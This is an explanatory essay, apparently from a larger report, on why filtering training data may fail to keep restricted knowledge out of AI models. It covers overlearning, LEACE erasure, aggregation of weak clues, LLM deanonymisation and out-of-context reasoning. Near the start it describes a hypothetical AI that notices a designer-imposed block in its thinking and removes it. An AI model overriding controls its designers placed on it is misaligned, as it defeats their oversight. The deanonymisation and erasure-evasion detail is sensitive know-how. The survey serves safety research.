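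SilentCal (2018), in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, describes a stand-in of this kind, although the post proposes a way to make AI safe and is not a reply to Yudkowsky. SilentCal imagines a question-answering AI that is certain its own actions have no effect on the world. Suppose the AI accidentally takes over a network of computers, which finish a calculation for it and send back the answer. The AI cannot accept that it caused this, so SilentCal expects it to settle on the closest available explanation, which is that another AI just like it exists and took over the computers. The AI would then have an almost complete account of its own situation, but would believe the account described another AI.

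Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to nine, so a schoolroom method called casting out nines shows that it is divisible by nine. The mathematician would have to forget the method, or at least fail to apply it to this one number. Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if someone told the mathematician to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). Because the answer follows from ordinary arithmetic, filtering out documents or breaking correlations would not hide it. Keeping the mathematician ignorant would require damaging their ability to do arithmetic.

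He concedes that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough for most practical purposes, and that standard is much easier to meet. A developer may be able to accept slightly worse predictions of the electricity bill, or an AI that has a tenth of a bit of information about the freezer.

A later reply, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, is more pessimistic. It considers an AI whose designers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences, to keep them from manipulating it. The AI notices a strange gap in its own thinking. It reasons that its designers probably put the gap there to protect it, but that a hostile superintelligence might have done so to hide itself, so it removes the block to rule this out. The post offers only this scenario and says there are obvious objections to generalising from it. The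 argument also requires an AI that can inspect and rewrite its own mind. It applies less strongly to data filtering, which installs no block for a model to remove, though a capable system might still notice what was missing and look for it.

### Attributes that nobody asked for

Researchers have looked inside trained networks for information that the training task did not require. In the best-known study, *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained networks on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. For each network, they then trained a second, small network to predict a different attribute using only the first network's activations in the last layer before the answer. They did this with seven datasets, five of which appear here. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

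| What the network learned to predict | Attribute predicted from its activations | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people it is | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Whether a patient's mortality index is above zero | Patient's age band | 16.0% | 32.5% |

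Song and Shmatikov describe these attributes as uncorrelated with the tasks, which is too strong for some of them. For instance, a person's identity determines their gender. But knowing only the gender would rule out roughly half of the 500 people and raise the accuracy of a guess to about 3 per cent, far below 34 per cent.

The result for race is the most relevant to data filtering. Song and Shmatikov trained a second gender network on faces of a single race, then tested it on faces of four races. It still recognised race with 61 to 62 per cent accuracy, almost the same as when the training data included other races, because the features that help to tell men from women also help to distinguish races.

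The second network learned from labelled examples of race, which weakens the experiment. Photographs contain information about race, so the result could mean only that the first network had not discarded it. A further test suggests that the original networks had learned something useful for predicting the sensitive attribute. Song and Shmatikov fine-tuned them to predict it from a small amount of data, and compared them with networks trained on that data from scratch. The fine-tuned networks did better on six of the seven datasets, by up to 15 percentage points. On the seventh, a set of medical records, there was no consistent difference.

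Medical images are a more surprising source, because radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, using three collections of more than 220,000 chest x-rays each, as well as CT scans, mammograms and x-rays of hands and necks. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient in a group than to a random patient outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.94 to 0.99 on chest x-rays and did nearly as well on x-rays from hospitals they had not trained on. They reached 0.81 on mammograms.

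The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. One result suggests that disease matters more than these figures indicate, since the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained a model on data with an equal distribution of diseases. But they never found a feature or region of the image that accounted for the models' success.

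Degrading the images did not remove the information either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers shrank the x-rays to 160 by 160 pixels, and models still did better than chance at 4 by 4. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones. In most cases, models did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. When one filter left only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an x-ray, but models still recognised race. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that it might be impossible to make medical AI "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race.

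Race is harder to predict from some kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately but were much worse at predicting race. What success they had with race did not carry over well to other hospitals. The models seemed to be predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups and inferring race from those. For a developer who wants to keep race out of a model, this indirect inference is still a leak, even if race itself is not visible in every image.

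Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to find race, so their study shows that the images contain information about race, but not whether a model would learn it without being trained to. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that address this, including one which found that general-purpose models of chest x-rays encode patients' protected characteristics. It also reports its own test of RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest x-rays without labels. A small network could predict from RAD-DINO's activations whether a patient had a chest tube, with an AUC of 0.93.

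### Erasing an attribute from a model's activations

If a network picks up an attribute from permitted data, one way to try to remove it from the activations is to train a second network to predict the attribute while the first learns both to perform its task and to make those predictions fail. Song and Shmatikov found that this censoring worked unevenly. The attacker's accuracy at predicting race fell from 62 to 53 per cent, with almost no loss of performance on the main task. With the tweets, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 38 to 34 per cent, while the network's own accuracy at predicting age dropped from 76 to 58 per cent.

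The alternative is to edit the activations of a finished model. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) developed a method that provably works, at least against linear predictors. A linear predictor multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, then sums the results and a constant. Belrose and colleagues proved that no such predictor can do better than making the same guess every time if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the attribute.

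The main step of the proof is to show that a linear predictor does no better than it would if every example in a group had that group's average activations. Because the predictor only weights and adds, its average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activations. The usual loss functions are convex, so the average loss over a group can't be lower than the loss on that average output. If the average activations are identical across groups, the predictor can therefore do no better at identifying an example's group than if it gave every example the same output.

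To make the averages identical, LEACE applies one formula to every set of activations $v$:

$$r(v) = v - W^{+} P\, W\,(v - \bar{v})$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average over all examples. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation. Belrose and colleagues proved that, of all the edits that would do this, theirs changes the activations least, as measured by average squared distance.

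Researchers used LEACE to erase gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, as it processed short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than by guessing, while a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The profession classifier had been better at recognising some professions in one sex than in the other, and the typical gap shrank from 0.198 to 0.084 after the erasure. But when the researchers trained a new profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

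The proof covers only linear predictors. Suppose an activation is always 0 for members of one group and −1 or +1 with equal probability for members of the other. Both groups average 0, so no linear predictor can separate them, but a predictor that squares the activation separates them perfectly.

Neural networks can compute squares and many other functions. He et al. measured how much this helps an attacker by applying LEACE to the activations of four vision models on photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear predictor scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the proof guarantees. On new photographs, it scored about 0.54 to 0.55. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90, so most of the information LEACE was meant to erase was still available to a slightly more complicated predictor.

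Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could block every nonlinear predictor of an attribute without destroying other information, unless the developer knew in detail how the data was generated. They note that, in the worst case, a model's activations could hold the attribute in something like encrypted form, which a developer would struggle even to find.

### When the attribute is part of the task

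Erasing gender did little damage because a classifier can predict most people's professions without it. Erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) does much more damage to a language model. Belrose and colleagues erased them from the input to every layer of several models and measured the loss on ordinary text in bits per byte. In a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73. In Pythia, a model of about the same size, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than ignoring the context and predicting each token from its overall frequency. Erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the damage came from losing grammatical information, which a model needs to predict the next word.

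The chest-tube example from He and colleagues shows where such losses come from. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the restricted attribute was the presence of a tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs. In a collection of 19,237 x-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without.

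Imagine an ideal diagnostic score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE has to make the two averages equal, and the simplest way is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. Two things then go wrong:

- A collapsed lung with a tube now scores 0.23, close to the 0 of a patient with neither, so the diagnosis gets less reliable.
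- Anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can tell a treated patient (0.23) from an untreated one (1), so the score now reveals the tube.

He and colleagues proved that some version of this conflict is unavoidable. If the task and the attribute are correlated, any edit that equalises the overall averages and keeps a linear signal for the task must leave a difference between patients who have the same diagnosis. On the real x-rays, LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear classifier's diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.77, down from 0.87. The AUC of a neural network's diagnosis fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, because the erased signal remained in nonlinear form.

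A gentler version of LEACE equalises the averages only within each diagnosis. It brought the linear diagnosis back up to 0.865 and leaked about as much as LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis. It isn't designed to hide the correlation between tubes and collapsed lungs, and no edit could hide this from someone who is allowed to know the diagnosis. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886 and removes about 0.15 of the 0.38 bits of uncertainty about whether an image shows a tube.

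In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call this fundamental leakage, because permission to know the answer to a task is also permission to know whatever the answer implies. A model's activations can reveal the answer and nothing more if the input completely determines the answer, since the model can pass on the answer alone. But many tasks have uncertain answers, such as whether a face is smiling. For these tasks, they proved that if the activations improve the best guess at the answer by some factor, they also improve the best guess at some other attribute by at least as large a factor, even for someone who already knows the answer.

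They tested this on about 13,000 photographs of faces with 12 labelled attributes. Whichever attribute a network learned to predict, its activations helped predict at least one other attribute more than they helped predict the intended one. When the researchers censored the attribute that leaked most, another leaked more than before, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. The theorem shows only that some attribute will leak, and it may be one that nobody minds revealing. Censoring did reduce leakage of the targeted attribute, so a developer who wants to protect a single attribute is more likely to succeed than one who wants a model to reveal nothing beyond its task.

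## How harmless pieces combine into restricted knowledge

A developer who reviews documents one at a time has little reason to remove a weak clue. But the model will also learn from millions of other documents, and it can combine sources that reveal little on their own into knowledge that none of them contains. This is called aggregation. It may take only two pieces that fit together exactly, or hundreds that each help slightly.

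### Two coins and a vote

Let A and B be the results of two fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. The restricted fact is S = A XOR B, which is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Someone who learns A still knows nothing about S, because B is equally likely to match it or not. Learning only B is just as useless. Someone who learns both knows S for certain. In terms of mutual information:

$$I(S;A) = 0 \qquad I(S;B) = 0 \qquad I(S;A,B) = 1$$

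Ordinary documents can work the same way. Suppose the company with many laboratories, half of which handle dangerous pathogens, gives each laboratory a random code name. A maintenance schedule lists every laboratory's address and code name, and a safety report lists the code names of those that handle pathogens. Neither document reveals whether the laboratory at a particular address handles pathogens, but anyone with both can find out by matching the code names.

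Suppose there are no such documents, only clues about one laboratory that are each right 55 per cent of the time. Each clue carries about 0.007 bits of information. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, with a coin toss to settle ties. Out of 100 clues, about 55 should be right, and chance typically moves that number by about 5 in either direction, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. Out of 400 clues, about 220 should be right, which is 20 more than half. The typical variation only doubles, to 10, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

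These figures assume that the clues make their mistakes independently, and real clues often don't. If 400 job adverts all copy one recruitment agency's template, they are closer to a single clue. When the errors of every pair of clues have a correlation of $\rho$, a set of $n$ clues is worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. Even a slight correlation makes a large difference to the vote:

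| Number of clues | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 76% | 62% |
| 400 | 98% | 82% | 62% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 84% | 62% |

A developer therefore can't judge how much a set of weak clues reveals by counting them. Measuring each clue separately would help a little, because the total information can't exceed the sum of the parts (0.72 bits for 100 clues) when the errors are independent. That limit doesn't apply to the coins, which together reveal everything even though their separate contributions add up to zero.

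Checking documents one at a time, even perfectly, therefore cannot determine what the whole collection reveals. Checking every combination is infeasible. The 410 million web documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered form about 84 quadrillion pairs, and far more groups of three. A developer who knows which pair to look for can protect the secret completely by deleting either the schedule or the safety report. Weak clues are harder to deal with, even when the developer can recognise them. Deleting 300 of 400 independent clues reduces the accuracy of the vote only from 98 to 84 per cent.

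### Subtracting one total from another

Designers of statistical databases faced this problem long before language models existed. Suppose a company lets researchers ask for the total pay of any group of at least ten employees. A researcher asks about a department of 20 people and gets £1,240,000, then asks about those who joined before June and gets £1,188,000. If only one person joined later, that person earns £52,000. The rule allowed both questions because each covered at least ten people. To refuse the second one, the database would have to keep track of every answer it had given, including answers to other people who might share them.

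Making every answer slightly wrong does not always fix this. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) works out when it fails. The paper considers a database that holds one secret bit for each of $n$ people, such as whether the person has a certain disease. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have a 1, and each answer may be wrong by up to $E$.

With unlimited time, the attacker can ask about every possible group and then look for a list of $n$ bits that agrees with all the answers to within $E$. The true database is one such list, so the search will succeed. Any other list that passes must be close to the truth. For the group of people whose true bit is 0, the correct count is 0, so the database answers with at most $E$. A list that agrees with that answer to within $E$ can have at most $2E$ ones in the group. The same argument applies to the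 people whose true bit is 1, so the list is wrong about at most $4E$ people in total. With 1,000 people and answers that are wrong by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

Nobody could carry out this attack, because 1,000 people form $2^{1000}$ groups. Dinur and Nissim's main result is a practical version that uses randomly chosen groups, and the number of questions it needs grows only a little faster than the number of people. If the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, an attacker can recover nearly the whole database in a reasonable amount of computing time. This is because a list that is wrong about a sizeable share of people will usually miscount a random group by something like $\sqrt{n}$, so when the errors are smaller than that, asking about enough random groups will show that the list is wrong. For a million people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, or 0.1% of the population,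 and published figures can easily be more accurate than that.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives the general lesson that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy, which a textbook by Dwork and Roth calls the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. Dinur and Nissim's work led to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what a database publishes.

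The attacker in the theorem chooses which questions to ask the database, whereas nobody arranges for the documents in a training corpus to report the most revealing counts. So although the theorem shows that vagueness in each source is poor protection when there are many sources and their errors are small, it doesn't show that a model could reconstruct any given secret from a large enough corpus.

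### What people have assembled from public sources

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis he had assembled from other people's papers. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict. Another group linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood to the fingers and toes, to viscous blood, clumping platelets and constricted vessels. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients with the primary form, but not in those whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

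Swanson's discovery shows that published papers can together contain a valuable idea that none of them states. It does not show how often this happens, because people remember it for having worked. Many arguments of the same form (a treatment affects the blood, and the blood matters in a disease) lead nowhere. Reading the papers also gave Swanson only a hypothesis, and it took a trial to find out whether it was true. For hazardous science, though, a short list of promising hypotheses might already be more than a developer wants a model to provide.

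A US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a more deliberate test in the 1960s, called the Nth Country Experiment. It asked three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. They took less than three years, and the laboratory's specialists apparently judged the design credible. This is strong evidence that keeping individual documents secret had not kept the subject secret. However, it was a single attempt by highly trained people with computing and technical support from the laboratory, and they did not have to obtain materials or build anything. The experiment also doesn't show how much the team found by combining sources and how much they worked out themselves.

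The US government's classification rules recognise aggregation. Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not reveal. The maintenance schedule and the safety report would be a clear example. As of July 2026, the order was still the authority for the federal regulation on classified information, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010).

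Under the regulation, an official can apply existing guidance if it already covers a compilation, but must refer a compilation that reveals something new to someone authorised to classify information in the first place. This division is sensible, but it relies on somebody noticing that the combination matters, which is difficult given the volume of decisions. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites government figures for 2017 of 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which apply earlier decisions to new material. Government-wide counts stopped after that year because the data were so unreliable. Harper mainly argues that agencies classify far too much. A rule that allows them to classify harmless items in combination gives them another reason to do so.

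The order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If an outsider gathers the same facts from newspapers and company websites, officials cannot use the order to classify the resulting compilation.

### Personal details from ordinary posts

Researchers have measured aggregation by language models most thoroughly for personal information. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested how well nine models could infer up to eight attributes of 520 Reddit users, including location, age, sex and income, from their comments. In one example, a commenter mentions always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, recognised this as a traffic manoeuvre used in Melbourne and correctly inferred where the writer lived. The comment would not reveal this to a reader who had never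 heard of hook turns, but GPT-4 combined it with general knowledge already in its weights.

GPT-4's first guess agreed with the researchers' judgement for 85.5 per cent of the attributes. The researchers had read the same profiles and could also see which forums the comments came from. They scored only the 1,066 attributes they were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the possible total, so the figure is not the share of an author's details that a typical profile reveals.

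The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed every place, name, date, age and number it detected. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55 per cent of the time, down from about 86 per cent. Accuracy fell most for the attributes that the researchers had rated easiest to infer, from 85 to 44 per cent. For attributes of medium difficulty, it fell only from 78 to 64 per cent. A data filter has the same weakness, since it is best at removing facts that a text states outright.

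In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge which snippets of text would let a model infer personal attributes. The participants did only slightly better than chance. This is a bad sign for human review of a training corpus, although trained reviewers looking for a specific secret would presumably do better.

A more recent study went beyond inferring attributes and identified people by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise what each user had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to guess in the remaining cases.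 Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These users had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the users' profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A smaller test used real anonymised interviews with scientists about how they use AI. The researchers judged that the agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, but they could not fully verify the matches because they had no answer key.

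Another of their experiments comes close to testing weak clues directly. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in a large general forum and in smaller specialised ones, reduced each user's posts in each place to a set of film reviews, and tried to match the two sets. Picking one person out of 9,781 requires about 13 bits, and an opinion about one popular film supplies very little of that. They set the method's confidence threshold so that 90 per cent of the matches it proposed would be correct. It then matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Some of this increase may arise because people who discuss many films probably also write more about each one.

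A larger pool of candidates offered less protection than one might expect. When Lermen and colleagues used language models to match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they found 68 per cent of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000, at the same level of precision. They also adapted an older method, which researchers had used to identify people from anonymous Netflix ratings. At 99 per cent precision, the older method found 0.1 per cent of the accounts and the language models found 45.1 per cent. Both methods had the same posts to work from, so the difference lies in how much of the information each could use. Lermen and colleagues think that a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals, and that language models mainly make the work cheaper. That matters a great deal if cost was the main thing keeping the information private.

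Agents can also build a detailed profile of someone whose name they already know. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person, and 93 per cent of them were correct. Human experts found about 15, all correct, in slightly less time. Computer scientists leave unusually full public records, and the 96 facts include some that a simple search would find, such as an email address. The researchers also tested ordinary chatbots without web access, and almost nothing they returned was correct. The agent had gathered its facts from the web, so filtering the models' training data would have made little difference.

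The same paper describes how an agent could unmask an anonymous account from facts that seem trivial. The account's owner posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a named conference, with the personal details covered up. In another post, the owner praises the food near campus, and the platform shows the post's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and affiliations, and the agent searches it for first authors at that university. If there is only one, the agent has the owner's name, even though no single source connects the account to that person.

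*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, a 2025 benchmark, formally defines this kind of case. It tests agents that use several tools to carry out a harmless request. In a valid test case, no single tool result is enough to infer the sensitive conclusion, but two or more together are. Each of those results also contains something the agent needs for its task, so a developer who withheld one would protect the user's secret but make the agent fail.

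### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than those drawn from one. But the respondents disagreed widely about whether investigating someone through public information invades their privacy at all.

Privacy law has a related difficulty, because it mostly regulates separate acts such as collecting, storing or disclosing a record. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue that some harms arise only from a sequence of acts. They call a harm compositional if each step is lawful in itself, each step is necessary for the harm, and the outcome violates the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information and has a real effect on that person.

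The main example is a cancer survivor whose national law lets them withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. With a chatbot's memory feature switched on, the survivor talks to it about their fear that the cancer will return. Later they ask the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. It drafts answers that don't mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break. The survivor submits the form, and the insurer's software rates them as a higher risk. The legal protection has failed, even though the insurer and the chatbot's provider never exchanged data and the insurer never learned of the diagnosis.

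KC and colleagues distinguish compositional harm from cumulative risk, in which each step adds some danger that a careful reviewer could see. A compositional harm is closer to the two coins, since a reviewer would be right to find nothing wrong with any single step. Their example doesn't fit this description perfectly, because hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons suggest a serious illness to any reader, and a reviewer who saw only the chatbot's draft might well object. KC and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the chatbot had already broken the European rule against using personal data for a new purpose. They reply that the company's stated purpose, personalised assistance, is broad enough to cover what the chatbot did.

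KC and colleagues argue about what the law should recognise, mainly in Europe, and give no evidence of how common such harms are. But the gap they identify applies beyond privacy. European data-protection law already deals with a single company that combines data from its own services. The gap arises when no company ever holds all the pieces, so each can review its own conduct thoroughly and still miss the harm.

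## How language models join clues scattered across training data

The agent that identified Hacker News users had each user's posts in its context when it searched for a match. A model in training processes only one batch of documents at a time, so two related clues may appear thousands of steps apart. A developer might therefore hope that the model will never connect them.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can connect clues scattered across their training data. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because many observations support one conclusion, and out-of-context because those observations appear only in the training data, not in the model's context when it answers.

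Their definition starts from a hidden value $z$. A process that depends on $z$ produces the training documents $d_1,\dots,d_n$, and another produces the test questions $Q$:

$$d_1,\dots,d_n \sim \varphi_T(z) \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

No document states $z$. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can do well on them only if it has worked out $z$. For a developer who filters data, $z$ represents the restricted fact, and the documents represent the data that remains after filtering.

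### Five hidden cities

In one task, Treutlein and colleagues hid the identities of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on statements of the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a known one.

One statement gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The city could be anywhere on a circle at that distance, and London fits about as well as Paris. If the distances are exact, a second one narrows the choice to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually identifies the city.

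The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so that a model could not place it from a near neighbour. They also added noise to the distances, in case the model had memorised the true figures in pretraining. They trained ten models, each with different code names, wordings and orderings. Each model trained once on 25,225 statements, 5,045 for each hidden city.

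The models learned to predict distances to far-off cities with an average error of 283 km. The researchers then asked them kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models correctly identified the city behind a code name 56 per cent of the time. On a multiple-choice question about local food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent. The fine-tuning statements contained nothing about food, so the models must have linked the code name to a place and then used what they had learned about it in pretraining.

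The same models did worse at predicting distances to cities less than 2,000 km away, probably because they had trouble producing numbers smaller than any in their training data. A similar failure could mislead a developer checking for restricted knowledge, since a model may fail one test of a fact and pass another.

### Coins, functions and parities

In the coin task, the documents recorded single flips of named coins. Telling with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time takes at least 122 flips. The models were poor at stating a coin's bias, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave the answer "0.8" more probability than those trained on the 70 per cent coin did. The researchers used this difference to identify correctly which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on.

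Another task gave 19 simple arithmetic functions random six-letter names, and each document showed one input and its output. GPT-3.5 could then correctly define most of the simple functions, such as $x + 14$. It could also work backwards from an output to the input, although it had only seen the input first. It even learned $x + 883$, which probably has few worked examples in pretraining text. It struggled with more complicated formulas, and it beat the baseline by only 6 per cent when it had to apply one learned function after another.

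In a harder version, each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without naming the function. When the researchers asked the models to pick the right pair of functions from a list of five, they did badly, though better than the baseline. This version is closer to a real corpus, where the clues to a secret don't share a label.

The parity task resembles a larger version of the two-coin example in the previous section. Each hidden variable is 0 or 1, and each document reports only whether the sum of several variables is odd or even. One document reveals nothing about any single variable, but enough documents together determine every value. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So fine-tuning can teach a model a fact that no single document reveals anything about, at least when the data contains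 up to 32,000 relevant documents and little else.

### Ruling out easier explanations

A model might give the right answer without having inferred anything. When asked to define an unknown function, it may output $x + 14$ because that is a common kind of answer. For most tests, Treutlein and colleagues therefore set a baseline by asking the same question about other code names and measuring how often the model gave the answer that was correct for the original name. A model that had learned the 19 definitions but not which name each belonged to would score 1 in 19. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines on all five tasks.

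The models' weights probably came to encode the hidden value during fine-tuning, rather than the models memorising the documents and combining them only when a question arrived. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, without the fine-tuning, up to 200 of the documents in its context and didn't let it write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parities. A model that can't combine 200 documents in its context is unlikely to recall thousands and combine them while producing an answer.

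This comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning works better than context in general, because the researchers chose tasks that suit fine-tuning and put far fewer documents in the context than they used for fine-tuning. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 made better use of documents in context than GPT-3.5 did.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. On three of them it was no better at the training task itself, which suggests that it was better at drawing the conclusion rather than at fitting the data. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not show how they differ. Treutlein and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs and wordings, and they thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety.

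### The same tasks on newer models

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2025. They used a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they added extra weights to every layer of the network, the model could answer almost none of the test questions. When they added them to only one well-chosen layer, the model did well on the function they studied and had some success with the cities. The effect therefore also occurs outside OpenAI's older models, but it can depend on a technical choice that has no obvious connection with reasoning.

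They also found that in many cases the extra weights had learned to do little more than add one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, which pushed them towards a concept the model already had. Training such a set of numbers directly, with no other change, also worked. Their explanation is that fine-tuning finds the existing concept that makes the distance statements easiest to predict, without doing any geometry.

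If that is right, it limits what a filtered model could infer. GPT-3.5 had learned a great deal about Paris before the experiment and lacked only the link between Paris and a code name. The same mechanism could not lead a model to a concept that filtering had kept it from forming. But Wang and colleagues offer this only as a loose hypothesis, and one finding does not fit it well. The numbers learned for a code name did not resemble the difference between the model's activations for the code name and for the real thing.

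Mehri and Schütze (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took facts that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned eleven open-weight models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, to associate places with these animals, such as Paris with "crab", without mentioning continents. A model that has found the hidden rule should also give "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

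The researchers did this with 70 kinds of fact, and success varied by kind. Success correlated most strongly with how well a linear predictor, the type LEACE is designed to defeat, could read the original answer from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92, and it was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how reliably the model recalled the facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the number of subjects and answers. Some facts were "inert", meaning that a model could recite them but not build on them. A developer who quizzes a model on its permitted facts will therefore not learn which of them could help it infer a restricted one.

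### When clues change behaviour

A model can also use what it learned in training to explain something in its context. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no sample dialogue from them. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies had one of these habits, and asked the model for its name.

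GPT-4o called itself Pangolin more often after German replies than before. It did not do the same with the other two names, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. The descriptions still had some effect on later training. When the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more vowel-initial words, a version that had learned about Axolotl picked up the habit more strongly than one that hadn't.

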